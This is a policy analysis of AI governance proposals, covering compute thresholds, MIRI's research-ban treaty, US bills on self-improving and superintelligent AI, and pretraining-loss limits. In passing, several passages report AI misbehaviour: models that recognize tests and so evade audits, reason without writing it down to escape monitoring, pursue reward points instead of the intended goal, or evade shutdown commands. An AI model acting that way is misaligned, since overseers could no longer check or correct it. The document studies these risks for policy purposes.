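The disclosure also complicated a debate in Washington over a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that would put the threshold at 10^25 operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in October that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30 he added that leading models use roughly 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed limit, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth of Sacks's figure. This weakens his comparison but supports his worry about the bill's reach, because if frontier models are smaller than people thought, a threshold low enough to cover them will also cover more startups.

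The sharpest debate was about international agreements. Many proposals for a pause depend on inspectors finding every data center large enough to train a dangerous model. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for these proposals. One of them, Plan A, would publish advances in training methods, on the assumption that inspectors were monitoring every cluster able to use them. Another commenter replied that secret projects would be easier than Plan A's designers had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

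Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs on the same forum, was less alarmed. "Most" does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models used more. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and thought that newer methods might cut this to a third, so a rival would still need around 10^26 to match it. If these outside guesses are about right, a secret project would need more than 3,000 H100s for a year, which inspectors have some chance of finding. That chance could shrink quickly, as the table above suggests, although a secret project would also have to discover or steal Anthropic's methods.

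Some proposed rules are based on the developer instead of the model. SB 53 already does this in part with its revenue test. A Michigan bill doesn't use compute at all and covers any organization that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Such a test would still cover Anthropic if its engineers became more efficient, but it would miss a small group that copied their methods.

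### Whether limits on computing reach new methods

The discussion so far concerns training finished models. The experiments that produce better methods use far less compute, and those methods make thresholds go out of date.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the study of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 that Scher cites. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how many operations developers used to work out each of 36 pretraining improvements, and how powerful their hardware was. About half of the improvements would still have been possible under a strict cap on each project, whether that cap was roughly 10^21 operations, the amount used to train GPT-2, or eight H100s.

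A cap of 10^21 operations is a hundred thousand times lower than California's threshold. The 2023 executive order also required companies to report computing clusters, but only those capable of 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100s. No government has proposed licensing every owner of eight chips, and a typical university laboratory would be over the limit.

Among improvements that used substantial computing, the amount needed roughly doubled each year. Training runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold designed for them misses a larger share of research every year.

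As a rough calculation, suppose the 36 improvements were equally valuable and a strict cap stopped exactly half of such work. A sixfold yearly gain would then fall to about 2.4-fold (the square root of six), and the compute needed to match a 10^26 run would take 2.6 years to fall below 10^25, instead of 1.3. The extra time would be useful if somebody used it to make models safer, but enforcing the cap would require policing nearly every machine-learning laboratory in the world.

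The true effect could be larger or smaller. The half that needed more computing may include the most valuable improvements. The list also includes only methods that worked, not the failed ideas researchers tried along the way. A successful experiment may run on eight chips even if the search that led to it used thousands. Kaplan explains how little computing most Claude models needed, but still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The computing used in the search would reconcile the two statements.

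If so, limiting the total computing a company uses for research would slow new methods more than limiting any single experiment. A total limit would be harder to enforce, because the same chips also serve customers and an inspector would have to tell the two uses apart. It would also become less effective as models get better at choosing experiments, the skill that Jaffe and Sherburn measured.

A MIRI study concludes that compute caps are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, so MIRI's proposed treaty bans certain kinds of research as well as capping training. A finding that caps alone were enough would have suited MIRI better, since it wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI.

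## Proposals to list and ban kinds of AI research, 2023–2026

A compute cap becomes less effective as methods improve, so a lasting halt to AI progress requires either repeatedly lowering the cap or stopping people from improving the methods. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) takes the first approach. It would ban systems trained with more than 10^24 operations, regulate those above 10^21, and have governments meet every year to revise the ban's threshold. The draft also lays some groundwork for a research ban by defining "algorithmic improvement" as an advance in AI techniques that makes advanced systems cheaper or quicker to develop, or makes AI more capable. However, no later article of the treaty uses the term.

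To hold the permitted capability constant while methods improve threefold a year, governments would have to lower the cap to 10^21 operations in a little over six years. If methods improved sixfold a year, the cap would have to reach that level in less than four.

Miotti's definition would have been hard to use as a ban because it describes results. Researchers find out whether a technique makes training cheaper by trying it, so a ban worded this way would cover only the experiments that succeed, and nobody can tell in advance which those will be.

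### MIRI's agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI published in November 2025, bans research as well as large training runs. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that applied these limits:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations, or use more than 10^23 to train an existing model further.
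- A run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and its code could use only methods on an approved list.
- Anyone could carry out a smaller run without permission.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

Sixteen H100s could reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. The upper limit of 10^24 is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models that already exceeded that limit in mid-2025.

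MIRI gives three reasons for restricting research as well as compute. Steady research progress would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous, and MIRI doesn't want governments to monitor those. Progress also comes in jumps that give little warning. MIRI cites an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at the usual rate. Finally, a different approach to AI might need far less computing, so a compute cap would miss it.

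Article VIII therefore restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance". ASI is artificial superintelligence, which the agreement defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. There are four classes of restricted research:

1. better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing needed;
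2. methods of training on scattered computers that would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the compute limits;
3. advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components;
4. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international body called the Research Controls division would sort this research into controlled work, which governments must monitor and open to review, and prohibited work, which they must prevent. The draft doesn't assign any of the four classes to either group. Member states could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work, or help anyone else do it. In an emergency, the coalition's chief administrator could change the boundaries at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

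The exemption for applied work that doesn't advance general cognitive abilities includes medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modeling and robots for specific tasks.

Under Article IX, each government would assign an agency to explain the restrictions to researchers in neighboring fields, punish violations severely enough to deter them, and run a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. MIRI suggests in a footnote that countries consider extending the definition of crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately tries to build superintelligence at humanity's expense.

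That system has a serious flaw because it would send dangerous findings to the United States and China, the two governments best able to use them. The reports would go to the Research Controls division, where every member country has a representative, and Article X requires the coalition's technical body to give those two governments everything it receives, unfiltered. If a university team stumbled on a very cheap way to train a dangerous model, both governments would receive the method, and each would have to trust that the other had not secretly used it.

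### Four sample projects

MIRI's agreement is narrower than another draft of the same article, the undated *Article VIII* on the companion website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders. That draft restricts any improvement to the methods used to create frontier models if it would increase capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop or use. It also restricts all research into computer-based AI beyond machine learning, and it has no exemption for applications.

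The table shows how both versions apply to four invented projects. Attention is the part of a Transformer that lets each word in a passage draw on the others, and it takes up much of the computing when passages are long. An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Interpretability tools help people work out what is happening inside a model.

| Project | Website version | November 2025 agreement | What an official would have to predict |
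|---|---|---|---|
| An attention method that cuts training costs by 10% | Restricted | Probably allowed | Whether the saving will grow in larger models |
| An interpretability tool that shows what each part of a model does | Allowed, unless it leads to better or cheaper models | Allowed, with a similar exception | What other people will do with the findings |
| A model that reads X-rays, trained by standard methods | Allowed | Allowed and encouraged | Very little |
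| An optimizer that trains any neural network in half the time | Restricted | Depends on whether half is "dramatic" | Whether it will work at full scale |

An exemption for applications is hard to apply to research like the optimizer, which adjusts weights the same way whether a model is learning from X-rays or internet text. A hospital team that invented it to save money would also have advanced general-purpose AI. The interpretability tool could cause a similar problem if it revealed parts of a model that do nothing, since a developer could remove them and run the model more cheaply.

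The attention method raises a different problem because small savings compound. A 10% saving is small, but eleven in a row cut the computing needed by a factor of more than three, which is the yearly rate of progress that MIRI worries about. Officials could correctly judge each one to be minor and still allow a full year's progress.

The agreement might also have missed the three important methods described earlier. The Transformer's stated purpose was translation, a particular application, and Christiano and colleagues' work training simulated robots with human feedback might have fallen under the exemption for robotics. Chain-of-thought prompting does not change a model's weights, and the agreement's definitions expressly exclude prompting from the methods used to create frontier models. A careful reviewer could still have caught the Transformer, because its inventors hoped to extend it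 beyond text. MIRI's commentary on Article VIII also says the ban should cover improvements in how finished models run, which would arguably include chain-of-thought prompting, so the definition and the commentary need to be reconciled.

### The price of a broad list

Under the website version, an official needs to know only whether a project is trying to improve the methods behind frontier models, which most proposals make clear. The narrower agreement requires the official to predict how large an improvement will be and whether it leads toward superintelligence. The forecasting experiments described earlier give little reason to think anyone can do that from a proposal.

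The broad list achieves this certainty by also banning harmless work. If 2,000 of the invented regulator's 10,000 proposals aim to improve training methods, and all ten hazardous proposals are among them, a ban on the whole class would catch all ten and stop 1,990 harmless ones. Reviewers judging proposals individually caught nine and stopped about 500 harmless ones.

MIRI would probably object to calling the other 1,990 projects harmless. In its view, the danger is partly cumulative. Each improvement lowers the amount of computing needed to build superintelligence, so even a modest gain in efficiency that threatens nobody by itself adds a little to the hazard. If that is right, officials don't need to find the ten dangerous projects, and their rarity is no objection to a broad ban. But if the danger lies mainly in a few unexpected discoveries, the ban stops a great deal of ordinary engineering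 to prevent them. MIRI argues that both sources of danger are real, though the case for a broad ban depends much more on the cumulative one.

The approved list of training methods is the agreement's most practical answer to this problem, because inspectors can compare code with the list instead of deciding whether an unfamiliar method is dangerous. New methods can't be used in larger runs until officials approve them, which delays useful methods too. The list doesn't apply to runs below 10^22 operations, and many of the experiments that produce new methods fall below that threshold.

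MIRI acknowledges weaknesses in its draft. It calls restricting research "normally a bad idea" but unfortunately necessary here. It expects the ban to be fairly broad within AI, and concedes that its definition of AI may need narrowing to exclude spellcheckers. It would rather limit what trained systems can do, but notes that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training. It also admits that governments could misuse the monitoring of researchers, though it thinks a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

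In an online discussion of the agreement, a sympathetic reader summarized Article VIII as a committee that decides what counts as research toward human-level AI and bans it. A member of the MIRI team replied that the group didn't yet have good answers about the article's details. The reader worried that a committee under heavy pressure to permit more research could draw a poor boundary and pretend it was a good one.

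The same reader offered some rough alternatives, such as requiring every project to declare a specific task, or banning any system that worked well when other researchers copied it into a different field. Anyone can run this portability test, and it would have caught the Transformer as soon as somebody tried one on a new kind of data. But it needs a working system, so it can't screen proposals, and it would catch nearly every good optimizer.

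### Khanna's plan to ban self-improvement

In September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, published a plan to certify new models, make companies liable for harm and create a federal agency, according to the news site Semafor. Later that month he proposed the Human Control Over AI Act, which would also ban models that recursively improve themselves until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. The act would ban this practice without listing the subjects it might be used on. Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, had not seen the bill, and only a summary appears to be public.

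The summary describes two kinds of banned model. Models that change their own objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement are fairly easy to define, because someone can check a log and see whether a change took place. It is harder to say when a model is recursively improving itself, since AI already helps with much of the work of building AI. The possible meanings include at least these:

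- A model writes training code that an engineer asked for and checks. Some large technology companies claimed in 2025 that AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code, so a ban this broad would stop most current development.
- A model chooses which experiments to run, and people decide what to do with the results.
- A model writes the examples or grades the answers from which its successor learns.
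- A model designs, trains and tests its successor, and people see only the finished system.

Only the last is clearly recursive self-improvement in the usual sense. Wherever the bill drew the line, it would need to specify how much human involvement is enough. Otherwise a company could have an employee approve every step without understanding any of them and claim the model was not improving itself.

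Khanna's approach still avoids much of the difficulty with Article VIII. Officials wouldn't have to predict whether a project will produce a dangerous method, because the ban depends on who or what is doing the research. The bill would also place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory, where they could watch how people and models divide the work. It names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI as the new agency's focus, which limits the number of places to inspect but doesn't settle what happens when others can automate AI research.

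Under the bill, employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorized system would face criminal penalties. Khanna consulted MIRI and other safety organizations, and told CNBC that the bill was meant to "give voice to the AI safety community". A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, also sponsored by Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligent systems, the trade publication MeriTalk reported.

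Other legislators want to measure AI self-improvement before deciding whether to ban it. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as Rep. Whitesides's office describes it, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology track these capabilities as they develop. It would not restrict any research, but it could supply the working definition that Khanna's plan lacks.

On December 7, 2026, California lawmakers introduced a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). One of the bills, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would also limit organizations' computing resources (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Computing is easier to measure than human involvement, so such a limit may be easier to enforce than a definition of self-improvement.

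### Would the Constitution allow it?

A list like MIRI's could fail in court even if Congress passed it. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider two policies: classifying AI research as the government classifies nuclear data, and requiring official approval before developers release a model. They support both, and one of them helped write MIRI's agreement, so their doubts about classification deserve attention.

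They conclude that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", so the government would have to show much the same direct, immediate and irreparable harm that Justice Stewart required in the Pentagon Papers case. Academic research would have the strongest protection. Commercial research would probably have some, although courts might treat it as a less protected kind of speech. Few judges have ruled on the classification of research, partly because prosecuting a leak may require the government to reveal more secrets in court.

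The argument for a broad list makes this test hard to meet. If the danger comes from thousands of small improvements adding up over years, the government can't easily show that publishing any one of them would cause direct and immediate harm. It might meet the test for a single paper that gave a recipe for a catastrophe, but to restrict only such papers, it would have to recognize them. In the *Progressive* case, the government could at least point to a specific weapon and a statute that covered it.

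Rules that apply after someone has made a dangerous model are more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than rules that apply while someone is inventing the method. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, but not model weights, which are billions of numbers that only a machine uses. The encryption cases *Bernstein* and *Junger* support protecting readable code but don't settle the question. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a licensing system for model releases if it has proper procedural safeguards.

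Courts usually give governments more room to regulate what people do than what they say, and running a training program looks more like conduct than speech. Article VIII, however, prohibits teaching and publishing as well as experiments. MIRI suggests that governments could begin with restrictions on publication and funding. Conditions on federal grants are legally easier to impose, but much of the leading work depends on private money. Restrictions on publication would reach private researchers but would face the strongest constitutional objection.

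Writing the ban into a treaty wouldn't solve this, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement can't free the government from the Constitution's limits. An agency also couldn't adopt the list by itself. Mark and Scher expect courts to require new legislation from Congress for a policy this important, and they worry that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

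Courts can also strike down a criminal ban for vagueness if an ordinary person would have to guess at its meaning or if officials could enforce it however they liked, and they are stricter when the ban affects speech. Phrases such as "significantly increase" and "dramatically reduce" look vulnerable. A graduate student testing an optimizer can't know in advance whether the improvement will be dramatic, yet might face punishment if it is. It would help to let researchers get a binding answer before they start and to punish only people who knew they were breaking the rule. The agreement partly does the first by having the Research Controls division answer questions about what the rules cover.

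The website version would be less open to this objection because "any improvement" is a clearer standard. But courts can also strike down a law that forbids far more protected speech than it needs to. Adding qualifiers would narrow the ban but make it vaguer, so reducing one legal risk increases the other.

### Finding banned research

Even with a clear and lawful list, a government would have to find people who broke the rules, and algorithmic research can be very hard to detect. A few people can work out an idea on paper, test it on a handful of chips and keep the results on a laptop.

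MIRI's proposal depends on there being few experts. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a core group, likely in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. The head of Amazon's laboratory for general AI said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget for such work. Around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. An agency could get to know a few hundred people but could hardly interview millions, and people outside the core group can sometimes have good ideas.

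The agreement would let American and Chinese officials interview former AI researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in organizations whose projects resemble banned research. Article IX of the version on the *If Anyone Builds It* website would also track researchers' whereabouts. People who reported violations would get legal protection and, if necessary, asylum abroad. Interviews with thousands of mostly honest researchers would probably cast suspicion on many more innocent people than violators, as polygraph tests do when given to thousands of mostly loyal employees.

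Inspectors could also request access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But every member of the coalition's executive council would have to agree to an inspection. The council would begin with only the United States and China, so either government could veto an inspection of its own laboratories. Each could use its intelligence agencies instead, and MIRI expects those agencies to do much of the monitoring.

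Chips are more useful for detecting projects that need many of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that inspectors could easily find a data center with 100,000 AI chips and could probably find one with 10,000. It describes detection as uncertain at 1,000 chips and possibly quite difficult below 100. The limit of 16 chips outside monitored facilities would therefore already be hard to enforce. Even so, eight chips would have been enough for about half of the improvements in MIRI's study, so a small team could make many such discoveries without breaking any hardware rule.

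Using a banned method would be riskier than discovering it. Anyone who used one in a training run of more than 10^22 operations at a declared facility would have to show the code to inspectors, who might notice something absent from the approved list. This could expose careless violators, but a careful team would train in secret or hold the method back until the agreement collapsed.

MIRI concedes that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice, especially if they worked outside machine learning. Its stronger argument is that a ban can slow research without catching everyone. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, and scientists make faster progress when they can publish, recruit and learn from one another. A secret group would lose these advantages. A ban could therefore delay dangerous AI considerably if progress depends on thousands of people sharing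 small improvements, but it would matter less if one group could find a shortcut by itself.

The argument also assumes that people do the research. MIRI would allow companies to keep running existing models, and it noted in 2025 that checking whether a model is helping with forbidden research is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. It thought this gap was tolerable because the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to speed up AI development by much. That reason is much weaker now, because by October 2026 the best model in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests was choosing AI experiments more efficiently than the best human expert. Inspectors who interviewed every expert in a country would miss work that one engineer had delegated to a thousand copies of such a model. To find it, they would have to monitor what people asked the models to do.

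## Triggers set by capability or harm, 2023–2026

An outcome-based trigger leaves research alone until a system shows a dangerous ability or causes harm. A ban on whole lines of research, by contrast, stops many harmless projects to catch a few dangerous ones. Under an outcome-based trigger, engineers could test any optimizer they liked, and officials would not have to guess whether a small saving in computing will matter. The trigger would also apply to a dangerous model built with an unlisted method or very little computing.

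These triggers apply only after somebody has built the system, just as the Wuhan scientists' stop rule could apply only after they had made a hybrid virus. The delay is especially harmful in AI because companies can immediately use a new model for the research that produces the next one. Most proposals therefore rely on an earlier sign that a dangerous capability is coming.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

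AI companies wrote the first triggers of this kind. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. These documents list capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or to automate AI research, that require the company to add safeguards.

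Companies have defined automated research in different ways. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy set a threshold at a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. OpenAI's April 2025 framework described a more extreme level, at which the company would halt further development until it had adequate safeguards. A model would reach that level if it amounted to a superhuman research scientist, which OpenAI labeled a leading indicator, or if it let the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months, which OpenAI labeled a lagging indicator.

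Testing a model against such a threshold is difficult. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model it had made, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including sets of research tasks for the model, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff who used the model.

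The research tasks had become too easy to show that a model fell short of a threshold. LessWrong user wunan pointed out that Anthropic had described all of its AI research tests as close to saturation, meaning that models already scored near the top. The survey was also unreliable, because it was small and offered too few answer options, and Anthropic counted one missing reply as a no. Earlier METR research had also found that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their own work.

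METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests after the model's release and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. A lack of reported problems with a model already in use doesn't help someone decide whether to build the next one. METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, although AI could greatly speed up research before it replaced researchers. It asked for indicators that would give earlier warning.

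Tests of publicly available models face a similar problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

### A ban defined by what a system can do

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would put a capability threshold into criminal law. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of the systems that nobody could develop or deploy. A system would count as superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US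 government.

A developer about to train a model would have trouble applying either definition. The summary doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or a leading expert, or how many tasks count as a broad range. Fortune's *"It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'"* (2026) describes the bill as covering systems that exceed human ability, but the summary also includes systems that only match it. A prosecutor who took the average person as the standard could argue that existing models already qualify.

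The phrase about easy modification creates another risk for developers, because it depends on what other people discover later. Chain-of-thought prompting showed how much better prompts can improve a finished model. Under the bill, a model could be legal when its developer finished it and become illegal when someone else published a better prompting method.

The disempowerment definition is closer to the danger that worries the sponsors, but nobody can safely test whether a model meets it. A laboratory can check whether a model finds flaws in software or deceives its supervisors, but only an attempt to overthrow a government would show conclusively whether the model's combined abilities were enough to do it.

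*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a lawyer's 2025 essay on LessWrong, objects to outcome-based bans on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human abilities. It argues that the law has to apply before a catastrophe and should therefore attach liability to risky conditions that come earlier, as health and safety law does. Nuclear law similarly controls the material for a bomb as well as the bomb. An equally measurable precursor is hard to find for AI, since compute, the obvious candidate, has become a poorer guide to capability.

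The bill does contain earlier controls. It would pause development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. The agency would also monitor frontier systems at every stage for warning signs, such as evading shutdown commands, and supervise the removal of such abilities. Most of the prevention would come from the pause, so the definition of "advanced", which the summary leaves out, matters more than the definition of superintelligence. The agency would have to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence too, but this would apply only if the ban had failed, and a system that met the disempowerment definition might be able to prevent its own destruction.

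Anyone who tried to break or get around the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution. The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But a laboratory training a larger model may sincerely expect it to fall short of superintelligence, whereas people building a nuclear weapon know what they are making. Criminal law usually treats an attempt as a crime only if the person intended the result. Under that rule, the penalties would fall mainly on companies that announce superintelligence as their goal, and those companies could respond by no longer stating that goal.

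### A billion dollars or fifty people

Anthropic wrote a draft federal bill that uses the size of the possible harm as its trigger. Politico obtained the confidential text in October 2026. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model's release only if the model could cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model's escape from its developer's control.

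Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess the laboratory and its models. The laboratory could pay them, as long as this did not compromise their independence. An evaluator who found a risk of this size would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department would then present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release. No other agency could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

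This procedure would affect very little harmless research. A developer would know who decides and on what grounds, whereas nobody outside the government knew this about the export order of June 2026. Any threshold excludes cases just below it, such as the $999 million in damage and 49 deaths that TechSpot uses to mock these figures. The word "could" is a more serious problem. Suppose one model has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing $2 billion in damage, and another is certain to cause $900 million. Read literally, the trigger covers the first model, whose expected damage is $200,000, but not the second. A judge would need a minimum probability as well as a minimum harm, and the earlier evidence on forecasting suggests that experts would disagree widely about the probability.

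The trigger also applies late, because a model must exist before anyone can evaluate it. As TechSpot describes it, the judge rules on release, so a company could keep using a dangerous model for its own research during the court case. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined stricter legislation in November.

### Pretraining loss as a shared limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a measure that is available earlier. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a passage of N tokens is

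loss = −(1/N) × Σ log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next).

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity because perplexity is e^loss, is this average on text the model has not seen, measured after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means that it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 corresponds to about 47%.

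Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI's abilities come mostly from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly make use of what pretraining has produced. A single number for how well a model predicts can therefore summarize abilities that nobody has thought to test. It saturates more slowly than ordinary benchmarks, and it means the same thing however much of the development work AI has done.

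Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Models at that level should also be better at recognizing tests, which would make them harder to audit. Pachocki therefore proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a stated safety milestone. One such milestone was a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior.

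OpenAI may already be close to that range. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to the company's figures for models since GPT-3.5 and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterward. 机器之心 reported a loss of 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model from November. At the recent rate, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the old rate, this would have taken about one and a half to two and a half years. Developers who wanted a limit at 0.70, the upper edge of the range, would have to agree on it by about February 2027.

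The acceleration could be partly an artifact of measurement. The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, and the company admits there isn't much of it. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement problem, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

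Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that tokenizers also make it hard to compare companies' losses. Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens has an average loss of 0.90, while one that divides it into 130 has an average of 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's range. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, and OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment wasn't hard. Developers would also have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

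### Kaplan's three objections

Two weeks later Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and praised Pachocki for going first. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit.

One objection is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. The table shows the figures Kaplan used, as 机器之心 reports them. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Loss figures can be compared only within a company.

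| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, so a limit on loss would have reflected little of the progress from reasoning models. A model with lower perplexity is also not always more accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a model predicts some text accurately and confidently, there must be other text that it gets wrong while its perplexity stays very low.

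Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make their loss look worse. A company could change its learning rate schedule at the end of pretraining, add a secondary training goal, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. These changes wouldn't necessarily harm the finished product, and customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. To look worse on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse model or lie about its scores.

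The last objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to use smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a flaw in how one of them awards points can teach a model to pursue points instead of the intended goal. Kaplan's evidence includes four recent Claude models that went through the later training stages together. On a scale where lower is better, their scores for misaligned behavior fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and four models are too few to settle the matter. The argument about flawed rewards is more persuasive than the scores.

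Pachocki, by contrast, worries that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

The first objection applies mainly to a limit based on loss alone, and Pachocki's proposal mentioned "other measurements". Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives unless a company deliberately sabotages the measurement. According to a comment under that post by Zach Stein-Perlman, even with a perfect measure, a limit on finished models wouldn't stop a company from improving its methods while it waits. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes a similar concern to Anthropic. When the limit is lifted, or if someone steals the methods, the accumulated improvements could cause a sudden jump in capability.

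### How much of the research AI is doing

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add several measures, including how much AI speeds up AI research and how closely people stay involved. Anthropic has published one figure of this kind. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, largely because Claude wrote much of it. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. An engineer who merges more code might also still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

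A better measure is how fast the models improve. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Their main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

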